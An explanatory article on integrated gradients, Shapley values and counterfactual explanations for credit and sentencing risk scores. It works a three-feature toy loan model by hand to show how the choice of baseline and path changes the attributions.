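# Integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations in lending and sentencing: how they work and where they mislead

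## What has to be explained when a model scores a person

Integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations are two methods for explaining why a statistical model gave a person a particular score. Lenders use such scores to decide who gets credit, and judges in some criminal courts have a score that estimates the defendant's risk of reoffending when they choose a sentence. Integrated gradients divides the score among the facts that went into it, while a counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different person for whom the decision would have gone the other way. Both are post hoc explanations, meaning a separate procedure produces them after the model is built. They can therefore be wrong about the model, and much of the argument over these methods is about how often that happens and who would notice.

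### Features, scores and thresholds

A feature is one input to the model, such as income or number of past arrests. The score is the number the model outputs, which in lending and sentencing is usually a risk of default or reoffending. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, for example from approval to denial.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe how a bank arrives at such a score. The bank starts with records of past customers, which contain each customer's features at the time of application and whether the customer later defaulted. It then trains a model by searching for a function that reproduces those outcomes from the features as closely as possible. To score a new applicant, the bank uses this function to estimate the probability of default from the applicant's features. It approves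 the loan if the estimate is at or below a threshold and declines it otherwise. Their worked example uses 50,000 simulated credit-card customers, ten features for each, and a threshold of 0.25.

In practice a person often makes the final decision with the score in front of them. In 2025, *AI workshops with banks 2025* reported that 13 banks had told the European Central Bank's supervisors that models supported human decisions on credit, although small retail loans sometimes went through automatically. At some banks, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked. None of these banks let a model keep learning after deployment, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025). This makes the scores easier to explain, because each model is a fixed function that anyone with access can run on as many imaginary applicants as they like.

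### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Real credit models are too big to follow on paper, so a toy one helps. It has three features, each running from 0 to 1. Credit utilisation, u, is the share of available credit that the applicant is already using. Shortness of credit history, h, is 0 for a long-established file and 1 for a brand-new one. Recent delinquency, d, is 0 for someone with no recent missed payments and 1 for someone with a serious record of them. The risk score is

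R = 4uh + 2d

and the lender denies credit when R is above 3. The score is in points and isn't a probability. One applicant, who has u = h = d = 1, will serve as the example throughout. That applicant's score is 4 + 2 = 6, the highest the model can produce, and the lender says no.

The term 4uh counts against an applicant only when u and h are both above zero. Someone who has borrowed up to the limit but has a long history (u = 1, h = 0) gets no points from it, and neither does a newcomer who owes nothing (u = 0, h = 1). Delinquency adds points regardless of the other two features.

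Lenders have a reason to want interaction terms like this one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that a conventional scorecard assigns a fixed value to each range of a feature, so 85 percent utilisation gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones. More flexible models can treat those two files differently. The direction of the effect in the toy model is invented, though. In their own simulated data, Sudjianto and Burakov made the same two features interact in the opposite direction, so that heavy borrowing counted for less in a young file.

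### Why there is no list of weights to read

A linear model's score is easy to explain because it is the sum of each feature multiplied by a fixed weight. When a declined applicant is compared with an approved one, each feature's contribution to the gap in their scores is the difference in that feature multiplied by its weight. Nair and colleagues start from this case and then observe that "even simple interactions" make the explanation less obvious.

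In the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, the weight of utilisation is 4h, so it depends on the applicant's credit history. When h is 0.5, raising u by 0.01 raises R by 0.02, but when h is 0, raising u has no effect. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly. For this model it is 4h for utilisation, 4u for shortness of history and 2 for delinquency. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for everybody, but in any other model it varies from applicant to applicant. This is why integrated gradients has to collect gradients at many points and add them up.

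Neural networks take this much further. A network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. One of the networks that Nair and colleagues fitted has ten inputs and layers of 23, 35 and 15 units, for a total of 1,575 connection weights, which is tiny by current standards. Even if the bank disclosed every weight, the list would be useless to an applicant, because past the first layer no weight belongs to a named input such as income or utilisation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time.

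Boosted trees are opaque in a different way. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no splits (is utilisation above 60 percent? is the file under four years old?) and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting fits many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by earlier ones, and adds up the numbers they assign an applicant to get the score. A single tree is easy to read, but nobody can keep track of a few hundred at once.

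Integrated gradients also needs a smoother model than a tree, such as a neural network. A tree's output is flat inside each group and jumps at the borders, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. But Singh and colleagues describe a sample of 13 banks that mainly used trees for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly for detecting fraud, though they warn against generalising from it.

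A large number of features can also make a score hard to explain. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a bulletin from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes car lenders whose models in some cases used more than a thousand features. The bureau's examiners found that these lenders had not checked whether their procedure for choosing the reasons for a refusal produced accurate ones.

### Four questions that people run together

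"Why was I turned down?" can be a request for any of four things:

- How did the model compute the score?
- What would change the score?
- Is the score right?
- Is the decision justified?

The question of how the model computed the score is only about the model. A good answer is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Developers ask this question when they debug. If a model has made a bad prediction because of an accident in the training data, an unfaithful explanation leads them to fix the wrong thing. Auditors ask a narrower version, such as whether race or sex affects the output. Lenders also have to ask it, because US law requires them to give specific reasons for a refusal.

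Applicants mostly want to know what would change their score, and they can use that information in two ways. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate recourse, where a person tries to get a better decision next time, from contesting, where a person tries to have the last decision revoked. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can use that for recourse. Learning that being white would have made the difference is useless as advice, but it is very good grounds for contesting the decision. For a defendant, contesting probably matters more, because so much of what goes into a criminal-risk score is in the past and can't be changed.

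Even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a mistaken score, so whether the score is right is a separate question. Sometimes the mistake is simple, as when the file contains a stranger's debt. More often it is hard to say what would make a score right in a single case. If an applicant with an estimated default risk of 30 percent repays in full, that doesn't refute the estimate. Huang and Grote conclude that reliability is a property of a model's track record. The network with 1,575 weights, for instance, ranked a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen non-defaulter about 79 percent of the time on customers held back from training. That figure is important to an auditor, but it doesn't show how the network works, and the auditor can rely on it only while future applicants resemble those in the test. Huang and Grote also note that developers and institutions must show that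 the model is reliable, whereas the person contesting a decision has to find the error in it.

An accurate score can still lead to an unjustified decision. The model may use a feature it should not use, or it may predict something other than what the institution cares about. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that infers the risk of recidivism from a defendant's recent criminal history. It penalises people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, because the record reflects policing as well as conduct. Defendants have good reason to ask whether a decision is justified, and courts are used to answering that question. As *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out, a legal reason typically appeals to a rule or principle broader than the case at hand. A list of feature contributions contains no such rule or principle. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence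 in Law*, argues on similar grounds that a technical explanation of a credit score without a legal justification complies with transparency rules in form only.

Inconsistent use of the word "justification" makes all this harder than it needs to be. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct, while in *The Case Against Explainability* it shows that the decision is right and just. Huang and Grote call these epistemic and moral justification and treat reliability as something close to a precondition for fairness, which seems sensible. The papers also disagree about whether a justification must describe how the decision was actually made. *The Case Against Explainability* counts explanation as part of justification, while *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) allows a justification to show that a decision is good without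 explaining how it was reached. Under this looser definition, a lender could justify a denial with excellent reasons that had no influence on the score.

These questions are also distinct in practice. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports more than 50 questions that users ask, drawn from interviews with 20 designers working on 16 machine-learning applications. It puts "Why not a different prediction?", "how could this case get a different prediction?" and "how well does the system perform?" in separate categories. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that no current method can serve the different purposes of developers, users and regulators at once. The person giving the explanation also has purposes, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that a malicious explainer could discourage someone from contesting a decision by choosing which explanation to offer.

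### Two kinds of answer

An attribution gives each feature a number for its share of the credit or blame for a single prediction (Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). In most methods, the shares must add up to the difference between this score and the score of a comparison input, called the baseline, which in lending might be an approved applicant. Integrated gradients works this way, as does SHAP, a family of methods that borrows a rule for dividing winnings from game theory. SHAP is among the most widely used methods in British finance, according to a survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Attribution is an attempt to explain how the model computed the score, not to predict what would happen if the applicant changed something in real life. A pay rise, for example, might also change a person's savings and borrowing.

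A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. In Huang and Grote's example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A search procedure finds the changed input by running the model repeatedly, which requires no access to the model's internals, and people with no training in statistics can understand the result. One decision usually has many such changed inputs, and somebody has to choose among them.

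Górski gives an example of an attribution and a counterfactual that might concern the same person. The attribution is that being 55 contributed 40 percent towards the rejection, and the counterfactual is that the lender would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. Someone who had only the attribution wouldn't know how much younger the applicant needed to be. The counterfactual gives that age, but leaves open whether age was the main reason for the rejection or a smaller factor that was enough to change the outcome. Both explanations would interest a lawyer, but neither establishes that the score was right or the decision justified.

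Both of these are local explanations, meaning that they explain one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all the people it scores. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers who want to know about their own case. For the toy model, the formula is a complete global explanation. A real model has no formula that short, so a global explanation of it is generally some kind of average, which can hide differences between groups. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, file age on its own looked like the least informative of six groups of features, because it had opposite effects for light and heavy borrowers that largely cancelled out. Among applicants using more than half their credit, a young file lowered the odds of default by about a third on average and an established one raised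 them by more than a quarter. Sudjianto and Burakov had built these opposite effects into the data, but a regulator who saw only the average could not have detected them.

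## How integrated gradients divides a score among the inputs

Since a linear model's gradient is its list of weights, it is tempting to compute a neural network's gradient at the applicant's own data and read it the same way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that this can go wrong even in a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f therefore rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, and no other input could have caused that change. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, which suggests that x didn't matter.

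Credit scores can flatten out in the same way. Suppose each of the first four missed payments raises a risk score, but further ones have no effect. For an applicant with six missed payments, the gradient for missed payments is zero, so an explanation that relied on it would omit what may be the main reason for the refusal.

### Two axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. If changing the pixels that a method ranks highest lowers the model's score, the method may have found the important pixels, or the score may have dropped because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They therefore started from axioms, properties that they thought every attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

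The axiom of sensitivity applies when an input and its baseline differ in only one feature. If the model scores the two differently, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient at x = 2 violates this axiom.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same attributions, however different the networks are inside. Otherwise, two lenders whose models always agree on an applicant's score could give the same person different reasons for a refusal.

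Gradients pass this second test because they depend only on the function the network computes. Some earlier methods, such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the first test but fail this one. They compare the input with a baseline, which lets them handle flat regions, but they then work backwards through the network one layer at a time, using finite differences in place of gradients. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so the result can depend on how the layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with two small networks that give the same output for every input. One subtracts 1 from the first input before applying a ReLU, and the other subtracts it afterwards. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, each of the earlier methods gave different attributions for the two networks. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to the first input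 and −0.5 to the second in both networks.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients uses the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, instead of only at the end. For feature i, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x, so the integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line. The formula multiplies this average by the change in the feature's value from baseline to input. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2 and the change is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

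This is no accident. Write g(α) for the model's score at the point α. As α increases, each feature moves at a constant rate of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the attributions. Hence

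Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores at the input and the baseline. It holds for any smooth path between the two points, by the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Sensitivity follows from completeness and the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero, so if only one feature differs, it gets the whole change in score. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues thought completeness especially desirable when people use the score's numerical value, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data.

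The original proof of completeness by Sundararajan and colleagues has a gap. It assumes only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, so the path could still run along a kink, where the gradient doesn't exist. ReLU networks have such kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂), which meets both conditions but has no gradient anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because its kink lies along the line x₁ = x₂. They prove completeness for functions with bounded slopes, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Ordinary networks have bounded slopes, and a kink that follows the path exactly is probably rare in a trained one, so the correction should rarely affect users.

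### The loan applicant, worked by hand

In the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, the declined applicant has u = h = d = 1 and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The baseline represents the best applicant the model allows, with a score of 0. A different baseline would generally lead to a different division of the score among the inputs.

Along the line from the baseline to the applicant, all three features equal α. The gradients for utilisation and shortness of history, 4h and 4u, are therefore both 4α, which averages 2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for delinquency is 2 throughout. Each feature increases by 1, so the attributions are 2, 2 and 2, and they sum to 6, the applicant's score minus the baseline's. The gradients at the applicant's own values would be 4, 4 and 2, which sum to 10, more than the applicant's score.

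For a real network nobody can do the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a sum. It divides the line into m equal steps, computes the gradient at the end of each step, averages the m gradients and multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With five steps, the toy model gives the following gradients.

| Feature | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | Average |
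|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Shortness of history | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Delinquency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attributions are 2.4, 2.4 and 2, for a total of 6.8. Scoring the applicant and the baseline shows that the total should be 6, so the numerical error is 0.8. The total is too high because the gradient rises along the line and each step is sampled where the gradient is highest. With m steps the total is 6 + 4/m, so 20 steps give 6.2 and 300 give about 6.01. Sampling the middle of each step would give exactly 6 here, even with five steps, because the gradients rise linearly.

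Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this check every time and using more steps if it fails. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value. Individual attributions can still be wrong when the total is correct, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another.

Even the exact figures of 2, 2 and 2 don't show how features interact. Utilisation and shortness of history get 2 points each, but neither would have added anything without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their paper that they had not dealt with such interactions.

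### Shapley values

Economists had already studied this problem as one of dividing the cost of a service among the people who share it. Integrated gradients corresponds to a solution that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Under Shapley's earlier rule, from 1953, participants join one at a time, and each pays the increase in cost when they join, averaged over all possible joining orders.

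For a model, the features take the place of the participants, and adding a feature can mean switching it from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The toy model's three features can be switched in six orders. Whichever of utilisation and history is switched first adds nothing, and the second adds 4 points. Each comes before the other in three of the six orders, so each adds 2 points on average. Delinquency adds 2 in every order. All three Shapley values are therefore 2, the same as the integrated gradients values.

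The two methods give different answers when the lender squares utilisation. If the score is u²h, the applicant is at (1, 1) and the baseline is at (0, 0), there is 1 point to divide. Under Shapley's rule, whichever feature switches second gets the whole point, so each gets 1/2 on average. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along the line, 2uh = 2α² and u² = α², which gives 2/3 to u and 1/3 to h. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the general rule for a product of powers measured from the baseline. Integrated gradients divides the product in proportion to the powers, while Shapley values divide it equally among the features that appear in it, a split Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call "naive". If one feature has a power of 100 and the other a power of 1, integrated gradients gives the first 100/101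 of the total and Shapley's rule gives it half.

It is less clear whether integrated gradients or Shapley's rule is better for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two quantities. At the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, the score is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of it to the first quantity, which is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley's rule gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". That seems right, because one lender might want to know which quantity was holding the score down, while another might want to know that both had to rise for the score to rise above zero.

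*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects integrated gradients to Shapley values. It divides each feature's change from its baseline value to its actual value into many tiny steps, then applies Shapley's rule with every step as a separate participant. Random ordering mixes the steps of different features, so all the features advance more or less together. As the steps shrink, the route approaches the straight line and, for a smooth model, the result approaches integrated gradients.

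### SHAP, and why lenders with tree models use it

SHAP applies Shapley's rule but defines an absent feature differently. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines a procedure that starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. After each one, it computes the expected output given the features revealed so far. It credits the change to the feature just revealed, then averages these changes over all orders. If the only thing known is that an applicant has used all of their credit, the expected output is the average score of people who have done that, whatever their histories.

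The name SHAP covers several calculations that can give different results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, relied on a result from game theory that only one solution has certain desirable properties. That result assumes a value for every subset of the features, but a credit model can't score an application with features missing, so someone has to decide how to fill them in. Sarpong and Commey compare filling them in from reference applicants with averaging over people who share the known features, and note that the two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent. Features in credit data rarely are independent.

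The choice can matter a lot to an auditor. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, of which the model used only three. When they computed Shapley values by averaging over similar patients in the training data, the seven unused features, including age and sex, got nonzero attributions. When they replaced features with a baseline's values instead, all seven got zero. A lender that used the averaging method could therefore produce an explanation that attributes part of a score to sex, even if its model doesn't use sex.

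Lenders still have a good reason to use SHAP because so many of their models consist of trees. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient-boosted models made up 32 percent of all uses of AI, about three times the share of the next most common type. It also found that 64 percent of firms used Shapley-based explanations. These figures cover uses such as fraud detection and insurance as well as credit. A tree's gradient is zero except at the jumps, so integrated gradients would give every feature zero and account for none of the score. Shapley's rule needs only the model's outputs, so it works despite the jumps.

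Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a great deal of computation. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and even after removing the repetition there are 1,024 subsets to evaluate. With a thousand features, the exact calculation is infeasible for a general model. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeExplainer, an algorithm that uses the structure of the splits to compute exact values in polynomial time. They estimated that getting similarly precise answers by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for a single dataset of kidney patients.

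Some lenders have tried to adapt integrated gradients to trees instead. Merrill, Ward and colleagues wrote *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) for the company ZestFinance, with American loan underwriting in mind. Their method follows the straight line and integrates as usual wherever the score is smooth. At a jump, it applies Shapley's rule to that jump alone, according to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020). Suppose a tree adds 4 points when utilisation is above 0.5 and shortness of history is above 0.6. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score jumps at 0.6, when only history is crossing its cut-off, so history gets all 4 points. Ordinary Shapley values would give 2 to each. Moving the cut-off for history down to 0.4 would give all 4 points to utilisation, so a small change in the tree can move all the credit from one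 input to the other.

Merrill and colleagues also raise a practical problem that applies to every method here. A lender that wants to approve a fixed share of applicants cares about an applicant's rank, not the raw score. Converting scores to ranks is nonlinear, so an exact division of the score among the inputs isn't a division of the rank. They argue that the attribution should include the conversion, and this seems right because the rank decides the loan.

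### Is it the only method that meets its axioms?

Much of the appeal of integrated gradients came from a claim of uniqueness. Sensitivity and implementation invariance alone don't single it out, as Sundararajan and colleagues made clear, so they added further axioms and argued in two stages. They started with path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route from the baseline to the input, straight or not. They claimed that only path methods satisfy four axioms:

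- implementation invariance
- completeness
- linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions)
- dummy (a feature that the model ignores gets zero)

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) claims that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The paper concedes, however, that averaging over several paths, as Shapley's rule does, also satisfies all of the axioms.

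Both stages turned out to be wrong as stated. The claim about path methods came from a theorem on sharing costs. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that this theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks in general. Once negative attributions are possible, some odd methods satisfy the four axioms. In the toy model, for example, a path could go once around the square of utilisation and history, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then take the straight line to the applicant. Utilisation would get −2, history 6 and delinquency 2. The total is still 6, but the explanation would count heavy borrowing in the applicant's favour in a model where borrowing can only hurt.

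Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the score. This excludes the path around the square. The remaining methods are those that follow a path without backtracking, and averages of such methods. Shapley values are one such average, so they still qualify.

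Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the claim about symmetry. The axiom restricts the path only when two features share both a starting value and a finishing value. With a baseline of zero, it forces all three features to move together for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), but it places no restriction on the path for an applicant at (1, 0.5, 0), so that path can curve. Lerma and Lucas gave a family of curved paths that satisfy the axiom, though they called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line.

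Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap by requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If an input differs from the baseline in every feature, changing the units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones, so the path must have the same shape in every case. Symmetry requires the path from all zeros to all ones to be a straight line. With this added requirement about units, integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path without backtracking and preserves symmetry.

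Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove the uniqueness of integrated gradients from other lists of axioms. One list includes proportionality, which requires that when the score depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's share is proportional to its size, measured from a baseline of zero. If a score depended only on an applicant's total debt across three cards, each card's share would be proportional to its balance, which seems fair. Proportionality is much harder to interpret when the features are income and number of arrests, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models.

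The corrected theorems are sound, but they show only that anyone who accepts a particular list of axioms must also accept integrated gradients. A lender could reasonably accept a different list, so the theorems don't show that integrated gradients is the right way to explain a loan refusal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### What people have used it for

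None of the five models in the 2017 paper involved credit. For a network that recognised objects in photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline. They compared a handful of pictures by eye and judged that integrated gradients picked out the distinctive parts of objects better than the gradient at the image did. For a network that graded diabetic eye disease, the attributions were concentrated on what appeared to be lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside.

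One text network predicted what type of answer a question called for. It relied on sensible phrases such as "how many" and "total number" for numeric answers, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, presumably because of an accident in the training data. In a network that translated English into German, most of the score for "morgen" came from "morning". That network was so nonlinear that the calculation took 100 to 1,000 steps.

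The chemistry result is the most convincing because it could be confirmed. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a target, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to examine the network's design. They found that the network wasn't combining information about atoms and their bonds properly, so it could not distinguish those atoms.

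Researchers still use integrated gradients widely, mostly in science and engineering. Recent examples include *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026), *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) and, somewhat closer to lending, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026). A common reason for choosing the method is that it needs less computation than some alternatives. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) rejects SHAP because it needs too much computation for long sequences of measurements, and *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry* (2026), a study of underground mining, makes a similar choice. A typical credit model has far fewer inputs than the models in these two studies, so saving computation is a weaker reason for a lender to choose the method.

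Researchers also keep publishing modified versions of integrated gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists variants for text, time series and the units inside a network, along with many that change the baseline or the path. The baseline is easy to choose in some fields. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's climate and weather, uses the long-run average of each quantity. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of 14 molecular models whose rules are known in advance, uses all zeros, because each model's output for that input means that no pattern is present. A lender has no such neutral input, since even an applicant with zeros in every field gets a score, and in the toy model that score is the best possible.

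## How the choice of baseline and path changes the attribution

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score, so changing the baseline changes which difference is explained. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare this to the speed of a car, which is only meaningful relative to something else. People usually assume a car's speed is relative to the road, but a lender has to choose a baseline.

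In the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, the declined applicant at (1, 1, 1) scores 6, and the baseline (0, 0, 0) gave attributions of 2, 2 and 2. The baseline (0, 0.5, 0) represents someone with no borrowing, no missed payments and a file of middling age. This person also scores 0, so there are still 6 points to divide. Along the new line, h rises from 0.5 to 1, so the gradient for utilisation, 4h, averages 3 instead of 2, and utilisation gets 3. The gradient for shortness of history, 4u, still averages 2, but h changes by half as much, so history gets 1. Delinquency still gets 2.

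The three-way tie has become a ranking, although the model, the applicant and the total are the same. Other people who score 0 produce other rankings:

| Baseline (u, h, d) | Utilisation | Shortness of history | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a product of two features and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines. They are right, but a declined applicant could easily misread the answers. In the third row, history gets 0 because the applicant and the baseline both have brand-new files. Someone who saw only the attributions would probably conclude that a new file did no harm.

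Shapley values have the same problem. With (0, 0.5, 0) as the baseline, switching the features one at a time also gives 3, 1 and 2. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, describes common situations where the two methods agree on tabular data and others where they differ.

### What each baseline treats as the absence of a feature

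A credit model can't score an application with a missing field, so the baseline has to use some value to represent a feature's absence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows how each of the usual baselines can go wrong.

Many software packages use a baseline of all zeros by default. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A reading of 0 would be fatal, yet its attribution would be 0 because it equals the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline image hides the importance of black pixels. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, add that zero is meaningless when numbers stand for categories. If a lender codes renting as 0 and owning as 1, a zero means a tenant, not a missing answer. Cui and Fan defend the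 all-zero input for images, arguing that people also judge a picture against black, but they acknowledge that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores when its input is completely black.

The mean applicant, which sounds like a neutral baseline, may not resemble any real applicant. Suppose half of a lender's customers have long histories and borrow to the limit, (1, 0, 0), and the other half are newcomers who owe nothing, (0, 1, 0). Every customer scores 0, but their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0), matches none of them and scores 1. With this mean as the baseline, the declined applicant's attributions are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which makes delinquency the main reason. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns of the same problem in models of physical systems, where the mean may be a state that never occurs.

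*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) proposed expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. To save computation, each sample uses one random case and one random point on the line from that case to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the attributions sum to the input's score minus the average score of the reference cases. For the two groups of customers above, expected gradients gives 2, 2 and 2. It avoids using an average customer who doesn't exist as the baseline, but the result matches neither real comparison. History accounts for all 4 interaction points when the baseline is the first group, and utilisation accounts for all 4 when it is the second.

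Expected gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks that Erion and colleagues ran on synthetic data, mostly by less than 5 percent. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background in images. They can also be unstable on tabular data. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) reports that when the input changed slightly, attributions from expected gradients moved about six times as far as those from integrated gradients on bike-rental data, and about twice as far on house prices. Some of this movement is probably noise from the random sampling. The user must still choose which cases to sample, and sampling from all applicants will give different attributions from sampling only approved ones.

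**Blur and noise.** Blurring a photograph removes detail in a way people recognise as missing information, but a blurred baseline gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours. The columns of a loan file have no natural neighbours, so Haug and colleagues had to shuffle them 1,000 times and average the results. The blurred baseline then performed almost identically to a constant one. Random noise can also serve as a baseline, but a random value can land close to the real one and hide that feature's influence.

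**A case from the other class.** The baseline can also be an example that the model classifies differently, such as an approved applicant. *GANMEX*, a method for comparing one class with another, takes this approach and criticises defaulting to a uniform baseline. This choice typically misleads by hiding anything the two cases share. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5, 1) scores exactly 3, just low enough for approval. With this applicant as the baseline, the declined applicant's attributions are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so a serious record of missed payments drops out of the explanation. Whether this is the right comparison for a credit denial depends partly on what the law requires a lender to explain.

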